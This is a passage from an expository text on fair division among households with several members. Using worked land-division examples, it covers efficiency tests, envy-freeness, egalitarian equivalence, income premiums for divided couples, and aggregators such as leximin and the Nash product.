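A new household member can also make the equal split efficient, as Ada's and Ben's spouses did. Suppose Eva's mother, Iris, moves in with Eva and Hugo, and her *a* is 0.7. Her rate at the equal split is 2.33, which widens the household's range to between 0.25 and 2.33, so it overlaps with Finn and Grace's range of 1.5 to 4. Iris won't give up meadow at a rate below 2.33, and Grace won't take it at a rate above 1.5. Trade in the other direction fails too, because Eva would accept a rate of at most 0.25 for meadow and Finn would need at least 4. The swap of 0.2 hectares that benefited the other four would lower Iris's score to 0.90. Anyone with an *a* between 0.6 and 1 would have had the same effect on the equal split.

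### Where the test needs care

The range test compares rates for small trades, so it can miss a gain from a large one unless preferences are convex. For an example without convexity, suppose two individuals each score a bundle at *m*² + *w*², so they would rather specialise than mix. If they equally split two hectares of meadow and two of woodland, both have a rate of 1 and the allocation passes the test. But if one took all the meadow and the other all the woodland, both scores would rise from 2 to 4.

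The convexity also has to be strict when the ranges only touch. Suppose one couple's rates are always 0.5 and 1, whatever land they hold, and another couple's are always 1 and 2, so their ranges meet at 1. If the first couple trade a hectare of meadow for a hectare of woodland, the two people whose rate is 1 are indifferent and the other two gain, so the original allocation was inefficient. However, no trade can strictly benefit all four people, so the test is still correct for this weaker form of efficiency.

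Carlier and Dana's *Pareto optima and equilibria when preferences are incompletely known* (2011) gives a counterexample of this kind with beliefs in place of tastes, and proves that the two notions of efficiency coincide when utilities are strictly concave. *Remarks on the first welfare theorem with nonordered preferences* (1985) also uses a strong convexity assumption to show that market equilibria are efficient in the full sense even when preferences are incomplete. For Eva, Hugo, Finn and Grace, preferences are strictly convex wherever a bundle contains some of both goods, so the allocation where their ranges just touch is efficient.

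The test also doesn't apply when a recipient has none of one good. If Ada always valued meadow at 2 and Ben always valued it at 0.5, their ranges would not overlap. But giving Ada all the meadow and Ben all the woodland could still be efficient, because Ben would have no meadow to sell.

### More than two goods

With three or more goods, each part has a price list instead of a single rate. Carlier and Dana show that the same principle holds. Each recipient has a set of price lists, which contains its parts' lists and all their weighted averages. If utilities are concave and every recipient gets some of each good, then no change strictly benefits every part exactly when at least one price list is in every recipient's set.

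Checking recipients in pairs is enough when there are two goods, but can fail when there are three. Suppose three couples hold meadow, orchard and woodland, and measure prices in hectares of woodland. Their rates at their current bundles are as follows.

| | Value of meadow to each spouse | Value of orchard to each spouse |
|---|---|---|
| First couple | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Second couple | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
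| Third couple | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |

Any two of these couples include a spouse from each who value the land in the same way, so no two couples can make a trade that benefits all four spouses. For example, the first and third couples each include a spouse who values meadow at 2 and orchard at 1. The third couple won't give up land worth more than 1 for a hectare of orchard alone or meadow alone, because one spouse values it at only 1. But both spouses value a hectare of each together at 3, and the first two couples can together supply them in exchange for land worth a little over 2. If the third couple get 0.03 hectares of orchard from the first couple and 0.03 hectares of meadow from the second, and give each couple 0.04 hectares of woodland, all six people gain.

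Carlier and Dana's result also reduces the problem to the ordinary one, in which each recipient has a single utility function. An allocation that gives everyone some of each good is efficient exactly when it is efficient for some choice of one utility function per recipient, where each function is either the utility of one of the recipient's parts or a weighted average of the parts' utilities. An analyst can therefore look for efficient allocations by assigning weights to each couple's members and solving the ordinary problem.

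After the swap of 0.3 hectares, Eva's rate is 0.46, Hugo's 1.24, Grace's 0.81 and Finn's 2.15. The allocation is efficient if, for example, each couple uses a weighted average of its two utilities that gives a joint rate of 1. It would not be efficient if each couple let one spouse decide, because no member of one couple has the same rate as a member of the other.

The same reasoning applies to bets. Rigotti and Shannon (2005), in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, describe efficient allocations when people have several probability estimates instead of several tastes. Suppose Ben still thinks the chance of a new road is between 30 and 60 per cent, and a neighbour thinks it is between 70 and 80 per cent. If both care only about expected value, Ben can sell the neighbour, for 0.65, a ticket that pays 1 if the council builds the road, and both gain by all of their own estimates. If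 the neighbour's estimates ran from 50 to 80 per cent, no price would let both gain by all of their estimates. Carlier and Dana prove that, for any number of people, some bet strictly benefits everyone unless their estimates have at least one set of probabilities in common.

### Why an efficient allocation with the guarantee always exists

The two couples found an efficient allocation by trading from the equal split. A more general proof shows that such an allocation exists for any finite number of recipients, parts and goods.

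Consider only the allocations that give every part at least the utility of the equal share:

*uᵢ*(*x*) ≥ *uᵢ*(*ē*) for every part *i*,

where *x* is the bundle that the part's recipient gets and *ē* is the equal share. Among these allocations, choose one that gives the largest total when the utilities of all the parts are added together. Call it the best allocation. It meets the guarantee because all the candidates do.

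The chosen allocation is also efficient. Suppose another allocation benefited one part and harmed none. It would still give every part at least the utility of the equal share, so it would also have been a candidate. But its total utility would be higher, which contradicts the choice of the allocation with the highest total.

The proof works only if some candidate has the largest total. At least one candidate exists, because the equal split qualifies. The amount of each good is limited, and because utilities are continuous, a sequence of candidates can't converge to an allocation that breaks the guarantee. The candidates therefore form a compact set, on which a continuous function always reaches a maximum. Without continuity, a part might want as much meadow as possible short of a full hectare but have no use for a full hectare, so it would have no best amount of meadow.

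These assumptions are weak. They don't require preferences to be convex, parts to want more of everything, or utilities to be differentiable. The proof also works with benchmarks other than the equal split. If the siblings decided that a couple deserved twice as much as a single person, they could use that division as the benchmark, and the same steps would produce an efficient allocation that every part liked at least as much as the benchmark.

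The existence proof adds up utilities without requiring a judgment about how Hugo's gains compare with Eva's. Applying any continuous, order-preserving function to Hugo's utilities leaves his preferences unchanged, so the candidates and the efficient allocations stay the same. A different allocation may then have the largest total, but the argument applies equally to it. A planner who used the sum to decide who should get what would need to compare Hugo's gains with Eva's, as they would under the approach in Mandler's *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics* (2016).

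In this example, rescaling the scores changes which allocation is chosen. With the original scores, a swap of about 0.39 hectares at a price of 1 gives the largest total that meets the guarantee. Eva and Finn score 1.18, and Hugo and Grace score exactly 1. Multiplying Hugo's and Grace's scores by three reduces the best swap to about 0.31 hectares and leaves both of them slightly above their equal-share scores. Both allocations are efficient. Without the guarantee, a swap of about 0.42 hectares would give the largest total under the original scores, but it would leave Hugo and Grace worse off than the equal split.

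Bade and Segal-Halevi prove the theorem by setting every part's utility for the equal share to the same number, then applying leximin to all the parts in the economy at once. A top-ranked allocation exists because one can keep only the allocations whose lowest utility is highest, then those among them whose second-lowest utility is highest, and so on through all the parts. Each step leaves a compact set, so some allocation always remains.

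The top-ranked allocation is efficient, since a change that benefited one part and harmed none would rank higher. It also meets the guarantee, because if any part were below its equal-share score, the lowest score would be lower than at the equal split, and the equal split would rank higher. This argument requires every part to have the same score at the equal split. If Hugo's scores were ten times as large as everyone else's, leximin could leave him worse off than the equal share even though his score was still the highest in the economy.

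For the two couples, leximin selects the swap of 0.2 hectares because it gives the worst-off person 1.020, more than any other allocation does. At a price of 1, efficient swaps that meet the guarantee range from 0.2 to about 0.39 hectares. Leximin selects the smallest of these, while maximizing the sum of the original scores selects the largest.

### Two recipients and no envy

With two parts and convex preferences, the equal-share guarantee also rules out envy. Preferences are convex here if a part that prefers one bundle to another also prefers any mixture of the two to the worse one.

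Suppose an allocation meets the guarantee, but Hugo prefers Finn and Grace's bundle to his own. By convexity, he would also prefer a half-and-half mixture of the two bundles to his own. The two bundles together make up the whole estate, so this mixture is half the estate, which is the equal share. Hugo would therefore prefer the equal share to his own bundle, and the allocation would break the guarantee. The same argument applies to every part of both recipients.

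An efficient allocation that meets the guarantee always exists, so with two recipients and convex preferences, some efficient allocation is also unanimously envy-free. Bade and Segal-Halevi also state this result for people with several selves. After the swap of 0.2 hectares, for instance, Hugo scores his own bundle at 1.02 and the other couple's at 0.94, and Eva scores them at 1.11 and 0.87. Finn and Grace's scores mirror these.

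The proof needs the mixture to be strictly better than the worse bundle. Suppose Hugo wanted meadow only for a flock of sheep that needs more than one hectare, so he scored a bundle by the amount of meadow beyond the first hectare. He would score both half a hectare and the equal share at zero, so the guarantee would hold for him if he got half a hectare. But he would still envy Finn and Grace if they had the other one and a half hectares. A mixture of the two bundles is never worse than Hugo's own, but the half-and-half mixture is no better.

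With three recipients, the argument fails because two bundles no longer make up the whole estate. In the siblings' market allocation, for example, Clara envies Ada. A half-and-half mixture of their bundles has about 1.17 hectares of meadow and 0.83 of woodland. Clara scores it at 1.13, higher than her own bundle, as convexity requires. But this mixture isn't the equal share, so her preference for it doesn't break the guarantee. Reaching the equal share would also require mixing in Ben's bundle, which Clara likes less than her own.

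When every part has at least its equal share and preferences are convex, nobody envies all the other recipients at once. If Clara preferred both Ada's bundle and Ben's to her own, she would also prefer an equal mixture of all three to her own. That mixture is the equal share, so the allocation would break the guarantee. The same reasoning works for any number of recipients. A recipient can still envy some of the others, as Clara envies Ada, and in some economies every efficient allocation leaves some envy of this kind.

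## Where unanimous fairness conflicts with efficiency

Bade and Segal-Halevi show that efficiency can rule out unanimous envy-freeness. Their example has two goods and three recipients, only one of whom has more than one part. To build such an economy from the trading example, suppose Eva had married Finn, and Hugo and Grace had stayed single. The three households divide three hectares of meadow and three of woodland, and everyone still scores a bundle at *m*ᵃ*w*¹⁻ᵃ.

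| Household | Value of *a* | Marginal rate of substitution at the equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Hugo | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Grace | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Eva and Finn | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.25 to 4 |

All four people have ordinary tastes, in that they want more of both kinds of land and prefer mixtures to extremes. But every way of dividing the land either wastes a possible gain or leaves somebody envious.

### Why all three bundles must be the same

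In an efficient allocation without envy, every household has some of both kinds of land. Anyone with only one kind would score their bundle at zero and envy any household that had both. If no household had both, this envy would not arise, but all four people would score zero and prefer an even split.

If Hugo had more of one good than the couple and at least as much of the other, Eva and Finn would both envy him. If the couple had that advantage, he would envy them. So if his bundle differs from theirs, he has more of one good and less of the other.

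Suppose Hugo has more meadow and less woodland than the couple. He doesn't envy them, so in his view the extra meadow at least makes up for the missing woodland. Finn cares more about meadow than Hugo does, so for him the extra meadow more than makes up for the missing woodland, and he envies Hugo. If Hugo instead has more woodland and less meadow, Eva envies him for the corresponding reason. Hugo must therefore have the same bundle as the couple, and so must Grace, whose tastes also lie between Eva's and Finn's.

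The step from Hugo's opinion to Finn's relies on the single-crossing property. An indifference curve joins all the bundles that one person likes equally. Two people's preferences have the single-crossing property if no indifference curve of one meets an indifference curve of the other more than once. On a graph with meadow on the horizontal axis, Finn's curve through the couple's bundle is steeper than Hugo's, and Eva's is flatter. A bundle on or above Hugo's curve is therefore above Finn's if it has more meadow than the couple's bundle, and above Eva's if it has less.

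For these particular scores, a little algebra gives the same result. Let *x* be the logarithm of Hugo's meadow divided by the couple's meadow, and let *y* be the same for woodland. Nobody envies anybody across these two households only if

0.4*x* + 0.6*y* ≥ 0 (Hugo doesn't envy the couple),

0.2*x* + 0.8*y* ≤ 0 (Eva doesn't envy Hugo),

0.8*x* + 0.2*y* ≤ 0 (Finn doesn't envy Hugo).

Subtracting Eva's condition from Hugo's gives *x* ≥ *y*, and subtracting Hugo's from Finn's gives *x* ≤ *y*, so *x* = *y*. Hugo's condition then gives *x* ≥ 0, and Eva's gives *x* ≤ 0. Therefore *x* and *y* are both zero, and the bundles are the same.

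### Why identical bundles are inefficient

An efficient allocation leaves no land unused, so three identical bundles must each contain one hectare of meadow and one of woodland. But Hugo would then trade away some meadow at any rate above 0.67 hectares of woodland per hectare of meadow, and Grace would accept some at any rate below 1.5. If Hugo gives Grace 0.2 hectares of meadow for 0.2 hectares of woodland, both their scores rise from 1 to 1.020, and Eva and Finn keep what they had.

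The new allocation is efficient, because Hugo's and Grace's rates are now both 1 and the couple's range still runs from 0.25 to 4. However, it isn't fair by the unanimous test, because each spouse prefers someone else's bundle to the one the couple shares. Eva scores Hugo's 0.8 hectares of meadow and 1.2 of woodland at about 1.107, against 1 for her own bundle, and Finn likewise prefers Grace's 1.2 hectares of meadow and 0.8 of woodland. The trade between Hugo and Grace created these two bundles without changing the couple's.

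Giving the couple extra land doesn't solve this. If Hugo has 0.8 hectares of one good and 1.2 of the other, the couple would need at least 1.107 hectares of each good for Eva and Finn not to envy the others, but Hugo would envy the couple if they had more than 1.020 of each. Taking the extra land from Hugo and Grace in proportion to their holdings lowers both limits by the same factor, so the minimum the couple needs stays above the maximum they can have without Hugo envying them.

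The conflict also arises with simpler preferences. *Fair Cake-Cutting among Families* (Segal-Halevi and Nitzan, 2015) assumes that each person values every hectare of a given kind of land equally, no matter how much they already have. In a version of the paper's example, woodland is worth 1 per hectare to everybody. Meadow is worth 1 per hectare to one spouse and 7 to the other, and 2 and 5 to the two single people. Comparing the no-envy conditions again shows that all three bundles must be identical. Both single people would then gain if the one who values meadow at 2 gave the other some meadow in exchange for 3 hectares of woodland per hectare.

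Someone with these preferences might be content with only one kind of land, so Segal-Halevi and Nitzan check that case separately. The households' bundles are identical, so if one household had no meadow, none would have any. All the meadow would be wasted, which is also inefficient.

### A warning sign

An analyst can use the reasoning in the proof to check for a conflict before looking for an allocation. With two goods and scores of the form *m*ᵃ*w*¹⁻ᵃ, the analyst marks everyone's value of *a* on a line. If one household has a member whose value lies strictly between those of two members of another household, the two households must have the same bundle. A series of such links can require many households to have the same bundle. If any two of those households have ranges of *a* that don't overlap, they would want to trade, so no efficient allocation is unanimously envy-free.

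In the example, the couple's values are 0.2 and 0.8, with Hugo and Grace in between at 0.4 and 0.6. The couple's disagreement therefore forces Hugo and Grace to hold the same bundle, although they have different tastes and would gain by trading. The conflict would remain even if each person's value changed by almost 0.1 in either direction, because the order would stay the same.

With only Hugo and the couple, there would be no conflict. They would still need identical bundles, but Hugo's rate of 0.67 lies inside the couple's range, so an even split would be efficient. More generally, two linked households have overlapping ranges, so a conflict requires a third household. The number of recipients also matters when couples share goods that can't be split. *Fair Division Among Couples and Small Groups* (Gölz and Yaghoubizade, 2026) finds that an allocation that is envy-free up to one good always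 exists for two couples but may not exist for three.

Adding a fourth household doesn't remove the conflict if its members also score bundles at *m*ᵃ*w*¹⁻ᵃ. Hugo and Grace would each still need the same bundle as Eva and Finn, so they would still want to trade with each other. The conflict also doesn't depend on how much meadow and woodland there is, because the argument about envy relies only on comparing bundles.

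But more disagreement can remove the conflict. Suppose Hugo's and Grace's households each contained one person with an *a* of 0.2 and another with an *a* of 0.8. All three households would have a range of 0.25 to 4 at the equal split, so the equal split would be efficient. It would also be envy-free, since the bundles are identical.

If only Hugo married, and his spouse had an *a* of 0.6 or more, his household's range would include Grace's rate of 1.5, and the equal split would again be both efficient and fair.

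The check can detect a conflict, but passing it doesn't prove that a fair and efficient allocation exists. It also becomes less useful as the number of goods grows. With meadow, orchard and woodland, each person's tastes are a point in a triangle instead of on a line, and Hugo's point is unlikely to lie exactly on the line between Eva's and Finn's. A household of three can still cause the same problem if its members' points form a smaller triangle with Hugo's and Grace's points inside it. By the same argument, everyone must then have the same bundle.

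Combining the couple's rankings differently doesn't necessarily remove the conflict between fairness and efficiency either. In the 2023 article, Bade and Segal-Halevi find that such conflicts persist even when recipients combine their aims into a ranking that is complete but not transitive.

### Three couples with similar tastes

Eva and Finn have the most different tastes of the four, but the conflict can persist even when people marry partners more like themselves. Bade and Segal-Halevi show this with an example of three couples matched in order of *a*, so that the woman with the lowest *a* marries the man with the lowest *a*, and so on.

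For example, suppose Eva is again paired with Hugo and Grace with Finn, and a third couple, Jane and Karl, joins them. The three couples divide three hectares of each good.

| Couple | Woman's value of *a* | Man's value of *a* | Range at the equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva and Hugo | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 to 0.67 |
| Jane and Karl | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.43 to 2.33 |
| Grace and Finn | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 to 4 |

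Jane's value lies between Eva's and Hugo's, so Jane and Karl must have the same bundle as Eva and Hugo. Karl's value lies between Grace's and Finn's, so he and Jane must also have the same bundle as Grace and Finn. All three couples must therefore have identical bundles. But Eva's and Hugo's values are both lower than Grace's and Finn's, so those two couples would want to trade.

Eva and Hugo can still swap 0.2 hectares with Grace and Finn, as they did before Jane and Karl arrived. But Jane would then score Eva and Hugo's new bundle at 1.063 and her own at 1, and Karl would score Grace and Finn's new bundle the same way relative to his own.

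If the six people could form households however they liked, they could avoid the conflict. Bade and Segal-Halevi suggest pairing the two people with the lowest values, the two in the middle and the two with the highest. Each pair then starts with an equal share and trades in a market according to its members' average tastes. For these six people, both kinds of land have the same market price, and the result is as follows.

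| Pair | Meadow | Woodland | Scores for their own bundle | Highest score either gives another pair's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva and Jane | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.20 and 1.08 | 1 |
| Hugo and Grace | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.97 |
| Karl and Finn | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.08 and 1.20 | 1 |

Nobody envies anybody, and all three ranges contain 1, so the allocation is efficient. Bade and Segal-Halevi leave open whether regrouping works more generally. Regrouping isn't an option for married couples dividing an inheritance, but a company that hasn't yet assigned people to teams could put those with similar needs together before dividing the office space.

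### Equal incomes don't guarantee equal treatment

The siblings' inheritance is a borderline case for the warning sign. Ada has the same tastes as Clara (*a* = 2/3), and Ben has the same tastes as David (*a* = 1/3). Neither sibling's value lies strictly between those of the spouses, so their bundles don't have to be identical. A fair and efficient allocation exists, but the market that Foley used doesn't produce it.

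Because Ada and Clara have identical tastes, they can avoid envy only if both are indifferent between Ada's bundle and the couple's. Ben and David must likewise be indifferent between Ben's bundle and the couple's. Efficiency also requires Ada's and Ben's marginal rates of substitution to be equal. These three conditions and the two limits on land give five equations for the six amounts of land in the three bundles, and many allocations satisfy them all.

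Bade and Segal-Halevi choose one allocation by giving the couple equal amounts of meadow and woodland. Ada then has 2*t* hectares of meadow and *t* of woodland, Ben has the reverse, and the couple have *c* hectares of each. Ada's score, *m*²*w*, is 4*t*³ for her own bundle and *c*³ for the couple's. Equating the two gives *c* = ∛4 · *t*, or about 1.587*t*. The three bundles contain 3*t* + *c* hectares of each good, and setting this total equal to 3 gives the following amounts.

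| Household | Meadow | Woodland | Cost if each hectare costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1.308 | 0.654 | 1.962 |
| Ben | 0.654 | 1.308 | 1.962 |
| Clara and David | 1.038 | 1.038 | 2.076 |

These bundles also passed the egalitarian-equivalence test when Clara and David ranked bundles jointly. Each of the four now scores their own household's bundle at about 1.119, so all four are better off than at the equal split. Everyone's marginal rate of substitution is the same as in the market allocation, so this allocation is efficient too. But the couple's bundle costs about 6 per cent more than Ada's or Ben's.

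No market that gives the three households equal incomes can produce a unanimously envy-free result here. Ada and Ben have different tastes and buy different bundles, so the couple's bundle must differ from at least one of theirs. If it differs from Ada's, she could have afforded it but chose her own, which she strictly prefers because her preferences are strictly convex. Clara has the same preferences as Ada, so she strictly prefers Ada's bundle to the couple's and envies her. If the couple's bundle differs from Ben's, David envies Ben for the same reason. This holds however Clara and David decide what to buy.

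The extra income needed depends on everyone's tastes. In the next table, Clara and David stay the same, but the tastes of the two single people vary. The table covers the case where both kinds of land cost the same and the couple buy equal amounts of each.

| Single people's values of *a* | Smallest premium that stops Clara and David envying them | Largest premium before they envy the couple |
|---|---|---|
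| 0.4 and 0.6 | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.33 and 0.67 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 4.0% | 14.0% |
| 0.15 and 0.85 | None needed | 31.1% |

In the top row, both single people's tastes lie between Clara's and David's, so no premium works. In the siblings' case, exactly one premium works. When the single people have stronger tastes than either spouse, more than one premium works. With values of 0.15 and 0.85, the single people's bundles are so one-sided that neither Clara nor David wants them, even when all three households have the same income.

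The premium can be much larger when a household is more divided. If Ada and Clara had an *a* of 0.9, and Ben and David an *a* of 0.1, the couple would need 44 per cent more than each sibling. Bade and Segal-Halevi describe an extreme case with three families who spend money on modern art and donations to charity. One family cares only about art, another only about charity, and the third has members of both kinds. To avoid envy, the divided family must spend at least as much on art as the art lovers and at least as much on charity as the charity lovers, so it needs twice the income of either.

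Clara and David need the premium because they disagree with each other, not because their household is larger than Ada's. Bade and Segal-Halevi point out that the result stays the same if each single-person household is replaced by a hundred people with identical preferences. A hundred people who agree can share a bundle as easily as one person can use it. Giving households income in proportion to their size would then make matters worse, because Clara and David would get a fiftieth of what Ada's household got.

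### Is the extra income fair?

Ada could object that each sibling is entitled to the same share of the estate, whoever they married. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan similarly say that each heir is entitled to an equal part of an estate, however large their family is. They contrast this with families who buy a holiday flat together, where each family's share of the year depends on how much it paid. Neither principle gives a household more because its members disagree. A family that paid for a third of the flat might resent losing a week because another family couldn't choose between summer and winter.

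But an equal claim to the estate doesn't determine how to divide the gains from trade. Ada and Ben both still prefer their bundles to a third of each kind of land. In the equal-income market, Ada and Ben would get all the gains. With the premium, everybody scores 1.119, so Clara does as well as Ada, who shares her tastes, and David does as well as Ben. On this view, the extra income only offsets the disadvantage of having to share one bundle.

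Ada would prefer the couple's budget to her own, although she doesn't envy their bundle. With 2.076 to spend, she could buy 1.384 hectares of meadow and 0.692 of woodland, which she would score at 1.33. Someone who thinks fairness requires equal purchasing power will therefore reject the premium, even though no one envies another household's land.

The premium also gives people a reason to exaggerate their disagreements when the executor can't check their tastes. Suppose David had the same tastes as Clara. In a market with equal incomes, meadow would then cost 1.25 times as much as woodland, and the couple would get 1.2 hectares of meadow and 0.75 of woodland, which both would score at 1.08. If David pretended to prefer woodland and the executor gave the couple the premium allocation, they would get 1.038 hectares of each, which they would score at 1.119.

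The premium is also harder to justify when an analyst has inferred the parts from one sibling's inconsistent choices, because that sibling would receive more than a sibling who knew what they wanted.

Paying the premium as money might not help the person it is meant for. If Clara controlled the couple's 2.076 and bought the bundle she liked best, David would score it at 0.66, well below the equal share. Bade and Segal-Halevi give a similar example with two couples whose husbands decide what to buy. The husbands' values of *a* are 0.9 and 0.1, and their wives' are 0.6 and 0.4. The couples have equal incomes, but each wife ends up with a bundle worth only three quarters as much to her as the equal share. Bade and Segal-Halevi suggest that fair allocations may therefore require safeguards for divided families, or for individuals within them. Giving Clara and David the land itself would be one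 such safeguard.

The argument for the premium is strongest when the disagreement is between real people, the executor can verify it, and the extra land benefits everyone in the household. Even then, it doesn't always work, because in Eva and Finn's case no premium removes all the envy.

### Egalitarian equivalence with two couples

Unanimous egalitarian equivalence requires one reference bundle that everyone in every household finds exactly as good as their own. This requirement can conflict with efficiency even when there are only two recipients. Bade and Segal-Halevi prove this for the original two couples, Eva and Hugo, and Finn and Grace, who divide two hectares of each good.

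A single person is indifferent between their own bundle and every other bundle on the same indifference curve, so there are many possible reference bundles. A couple has two such curves, one for each spouse. When their preferences have the single-crossing property, the curves meet only at the couple's own bundle, so it is the only possible reference bundle.

To check this for Eva and Hugo, let *x* be the logarithm of the ratio of the reference amount of meadow to the amount they have, and let *y* be the same for woodland. Eva is indifferent only if 0.2*x* + 0.8*y* = 0, and Hugo only if 0.4*x* + 0.6*y* = 0. Subtracting one equation from the other gives *x* = *y*, so both must be zero. The same reasoning applies to Finn and Grace, so both couples must hold the reference bundle, and their bundles are therefore identical.

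If the couples use all the land, this division is the equal split, which is inefficient because their ranges don't overlap there. A reference bundle with only one kind of land doesn't help, because all four people would then score zero.

After the couples swap 0.2 hectares, the allocation is efficient and nobody envies anybody. But the only reference bundle that works for Eva and Hugo is 0.8 hectares of meadow and 1.2 of woodland, and the only one that works for Finn and Grace is 1.2 hectares of meadow and 0.8 of woodland, so no single bundle can serve as the reference for all four.

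The opposite problem arises when Eva and Finn are married to each other and Hugo and Grace are single. No efficient allocation is then unanimously envy-free, but one is unanimously egalitarian-equivalent. The couple get about 1.013 hectares of each good, which is also the reference bundle. Hugo gets 0.795 hectares of meadow and 1.192 of woodland, and Grace gets the reverse. Hugo and Grace are each indifferent between their own bundle and the reference bundle, so the allocation is unanimously egalitarian-equivalent. Eva still envies Hugo because she scores his bundle at 1.099, higher than her own.

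| Households | Efficient and unanimously envy-free? | Efficient and unanimously egalitarian-equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Ada; Ben; Clara and David | Possible | Possible |
| Eva and Hugo; Finn and Grace | Possible | Impossible |
| Eva and Finn; Hugo; Grace | Impossible | Possible |
| Eva and Hugo; Jane and Karl; Finn and Grace | Impossible | Impossible |

Egalitarian equivalence can conflict with efficiency when at least two households are divided. The only possible reference bundle for a divided household is its own, so all divided households must hold the same bundle. If the ranges of two such households don't overlap when they do, no efficient allocation is egalitarian equivalent. A single divided household is less of a problem because its bundle can be the reference for everyone else.

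With three goods, a couple's indifference curves become surfaces, and two surfaces usually meet along a curve instead of at a single point. The couple then has many possible reference bundles, as a single person does with two goods. If a child with different tastes also has a veto, the family's three surfaces may again meet only at the bundle the family already has.

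## Choosing a weaker test when unanimity is impossible

When Eva and Finn share one bundle and Hugo and Grace live alone, every efficient division leaves somebody envious. An executor who doesn't want to waste land has to weaken the tests for envy and egalitarian equivalence. The equal-share guarantee can stay as it is, because some efficient allocation always gives every part at least the equal share.

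After Hugo and Grace swap 0.2 hectares, Eva and Finn score the three bundles as follows.

| Bundle | Meadow | Woodland | Eva's score | Finn's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva and Finn's | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hugo's | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.107 | 0.868 |
| Grace's | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.868 | 1.107 |

Eva envies Hugo and Finn envies Grace, but it's less clear whether the household envies anybody. The executor could settle this with an aggregator, a complete and transitive ranking for the whole household. It must rank one bundle at least as high as another whenever every member does, and strictly higher if some member also strictly prefers it. Leximin and adding up the scores are two examples. The executor could also accept any allocation that is envy-free by at least one aggregator, without saying which aggregator is right. Or the executor could require that at least one member of each household envies nobody,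 or let a majority of the members decide.

### Every aggregator, or at least one

An allocation is unanimously envy-free exactly when it is envy-free by every aggregator, since the parts agree on a comparison exactly when every aggregator does. If one spouse disagrees, some aggregator ranks the bundles as that spouse does. Hugo's bundle would raise Eva's score by 0.107 and lower Finn's by 0.132, so adding the scores ranks the couple's own bundle higher. But if Eva's score counts double, her gain of 0.213 outweighs Finn's loss. Bade and Segal-Halevi use the same step for any number of parts, since a large enough weight on one part always outweighs the others. The same result holds for egalitarian equivalence, provided every aggregator uses the same reference bundle.

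An allocation is envy-free by at least one aggregator exactly when no recipient unanimously prefers another's bundle to its own. The 2020 paper calls this "collective" envy-freeness. It is the less demanding of the two ways to interpret Clara and David's envy of Ada.

One half of the proof is short. If a household unanimously preferred Hugo's bundle to its own, every aggregator would have to rank Hugo's bundle higher too, so the household could not be free of envy under any of them.

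The other half requires a single aggregator that works for all the comparisons at once. Neither spouse's own ranking will do here, because Finn objects to Hugo's bundle and Eva objects to Grace's. Bade and Segal-Halevi shift each part's scores so that the recipient's own bundle is worth zero to every part, and then rank bundles by

α · min *uᵢ*(*x*) + Σ *uᵢ*(*x*),

where α is a positive number and the minimum and the sum are over the recipient's parts. This is an aggregator, because the total rises whenever one part gains and no part loses. Now take any other recipient's bundle. If every part is indifferent, that bundle also totals zero. Otherwise at least one part must score it below zero, since the preference for it isn't unanimous, and a large enough α then makes the total negative. There are only finitely many other bundles, so one value of α is enough for all of them.

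The aggregator in this proof depends on the allocation. Bade and Segal-Halevi note that several allocations in an economy may pass the test even though no single aggregator approves them all.

The test alone also offers little protection. Suppose the three households trade in a market with equal incomes, and Finn decides what the couple buy. Meadow then costs 1.5 times as much as woodland, and the couple get 1.33 hectares of meadow and 0.5 of woodland. The allocation is efficient, and it passes the test because Finn prefers the couple's bundle to anyone else's. But Eva scores it at 0.61, far below the equal share. Bade and Segal-Halevi's two possibility theorems therefore combine the weaker tests with the equal-share guarantee for every part.

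### No envy by leximin

Suppose every part wants more of each good and has strictly convex preferences. If every part's score for the equal share is set to the same number, then some efficient allocation is envy-free by leximin and at least as good as the equal share for every part.

The proof uses Foley's market with equal incomes, but each household buys the affordable bundle that gives its worst-off member the highest score. Only one bundle can do this, because if two tied, a half-and-half mixture of them would also be affordable and, by strict convexity, would give every member more than the tied score. Leximin uses the better-off members' scores only to break ties, so it selects the same bundle.

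As in Foley's argument, each household could have bought the equal share or any other household's bundle. Its worst-off member is therefore at least as well off as with the equal share, and the household envies no other household when it compares bundles by leximin.

Foley's efficiency argument also applies here. If another allocation benefited one part and harmed none, no household would rank its new bundle below its old one by leximin. Each household's old bundle was the single best one it could afford, so any household with a different bundle would hold something it couldn't afford, and the bundles together would cost more than all the land is worth.

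For Eva, Finn, Hugo and Grace, the equilibrium prices of meadow and woodland are equal. Eva and Finn maximize the lower of their two scores by buying one hectare of each, while Hugo and Grace buy the bundles in the table. The couple's lower score is 1 for their own bundle and 0.868 for either of the other two, so under leximin the household envies nobody. Eva would still rather have Hugo's bundle, but this does not count as household envy under leximin because exchanging bundles would leave Finn worse off than Eva is now.

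### Egalitarian equivalence by the Nash product

For egalitarian equivalence, Bade and Segal-Halevi use an aggregator based on John Nash's theory of bargaining. It multiplies the members' gains over the equal share, as if the household would have to take the equal share when its members couldn't agree. For Eva and Hugo as a couple, the Nash product of a bundle *x* is

(*u*_Eva(*x*) − 1) × (*u*_Hugo(*x*) − 1).

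The product ranks only bundles that every member prefers to the equal share, so the aggregator uses leximin for the rest.

If every part prefers more of each good to less and has strictly convex preferences, some efficient allocation gives every part at least its equal share and is egalitarian-equivalent under this aggregator. The proof resembles Pazner and Schmeidler's method of gradually enlarging a reference bundle.

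If the equal split is efficient, it passes the test with the equal share as the reference bundle. If not, some other allocation benefits at least one part of a household and harms none. Moving halfway to that allocation benefits every part of the households whose bundles change, and those households can give the others a little land. Everyone is then better off than with the equal share, so the reference bundle can be enlarged.

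The executor keeps enlarging the reference bundle as long as the available land can give every household a Nash product at least as high as that bundle would. The final allocation is efficient, and every household is indifferent between its own bundle and the reference bundle, for the same reasons as in Pazner and Schmeidler's method.

When Eva and Hugo divided two hectares of each good with Finn and Grace, no efficient allocation was unanimously egalitarian-equivalent. If the test uses the Nash product instead of unanimity, the process stops at a reference bundle of about 1.049 hectares of each good, and the couples swap about 0.255 hectares.

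| | Eva | Hugo | Product of their gains |
|---|---|---|---|
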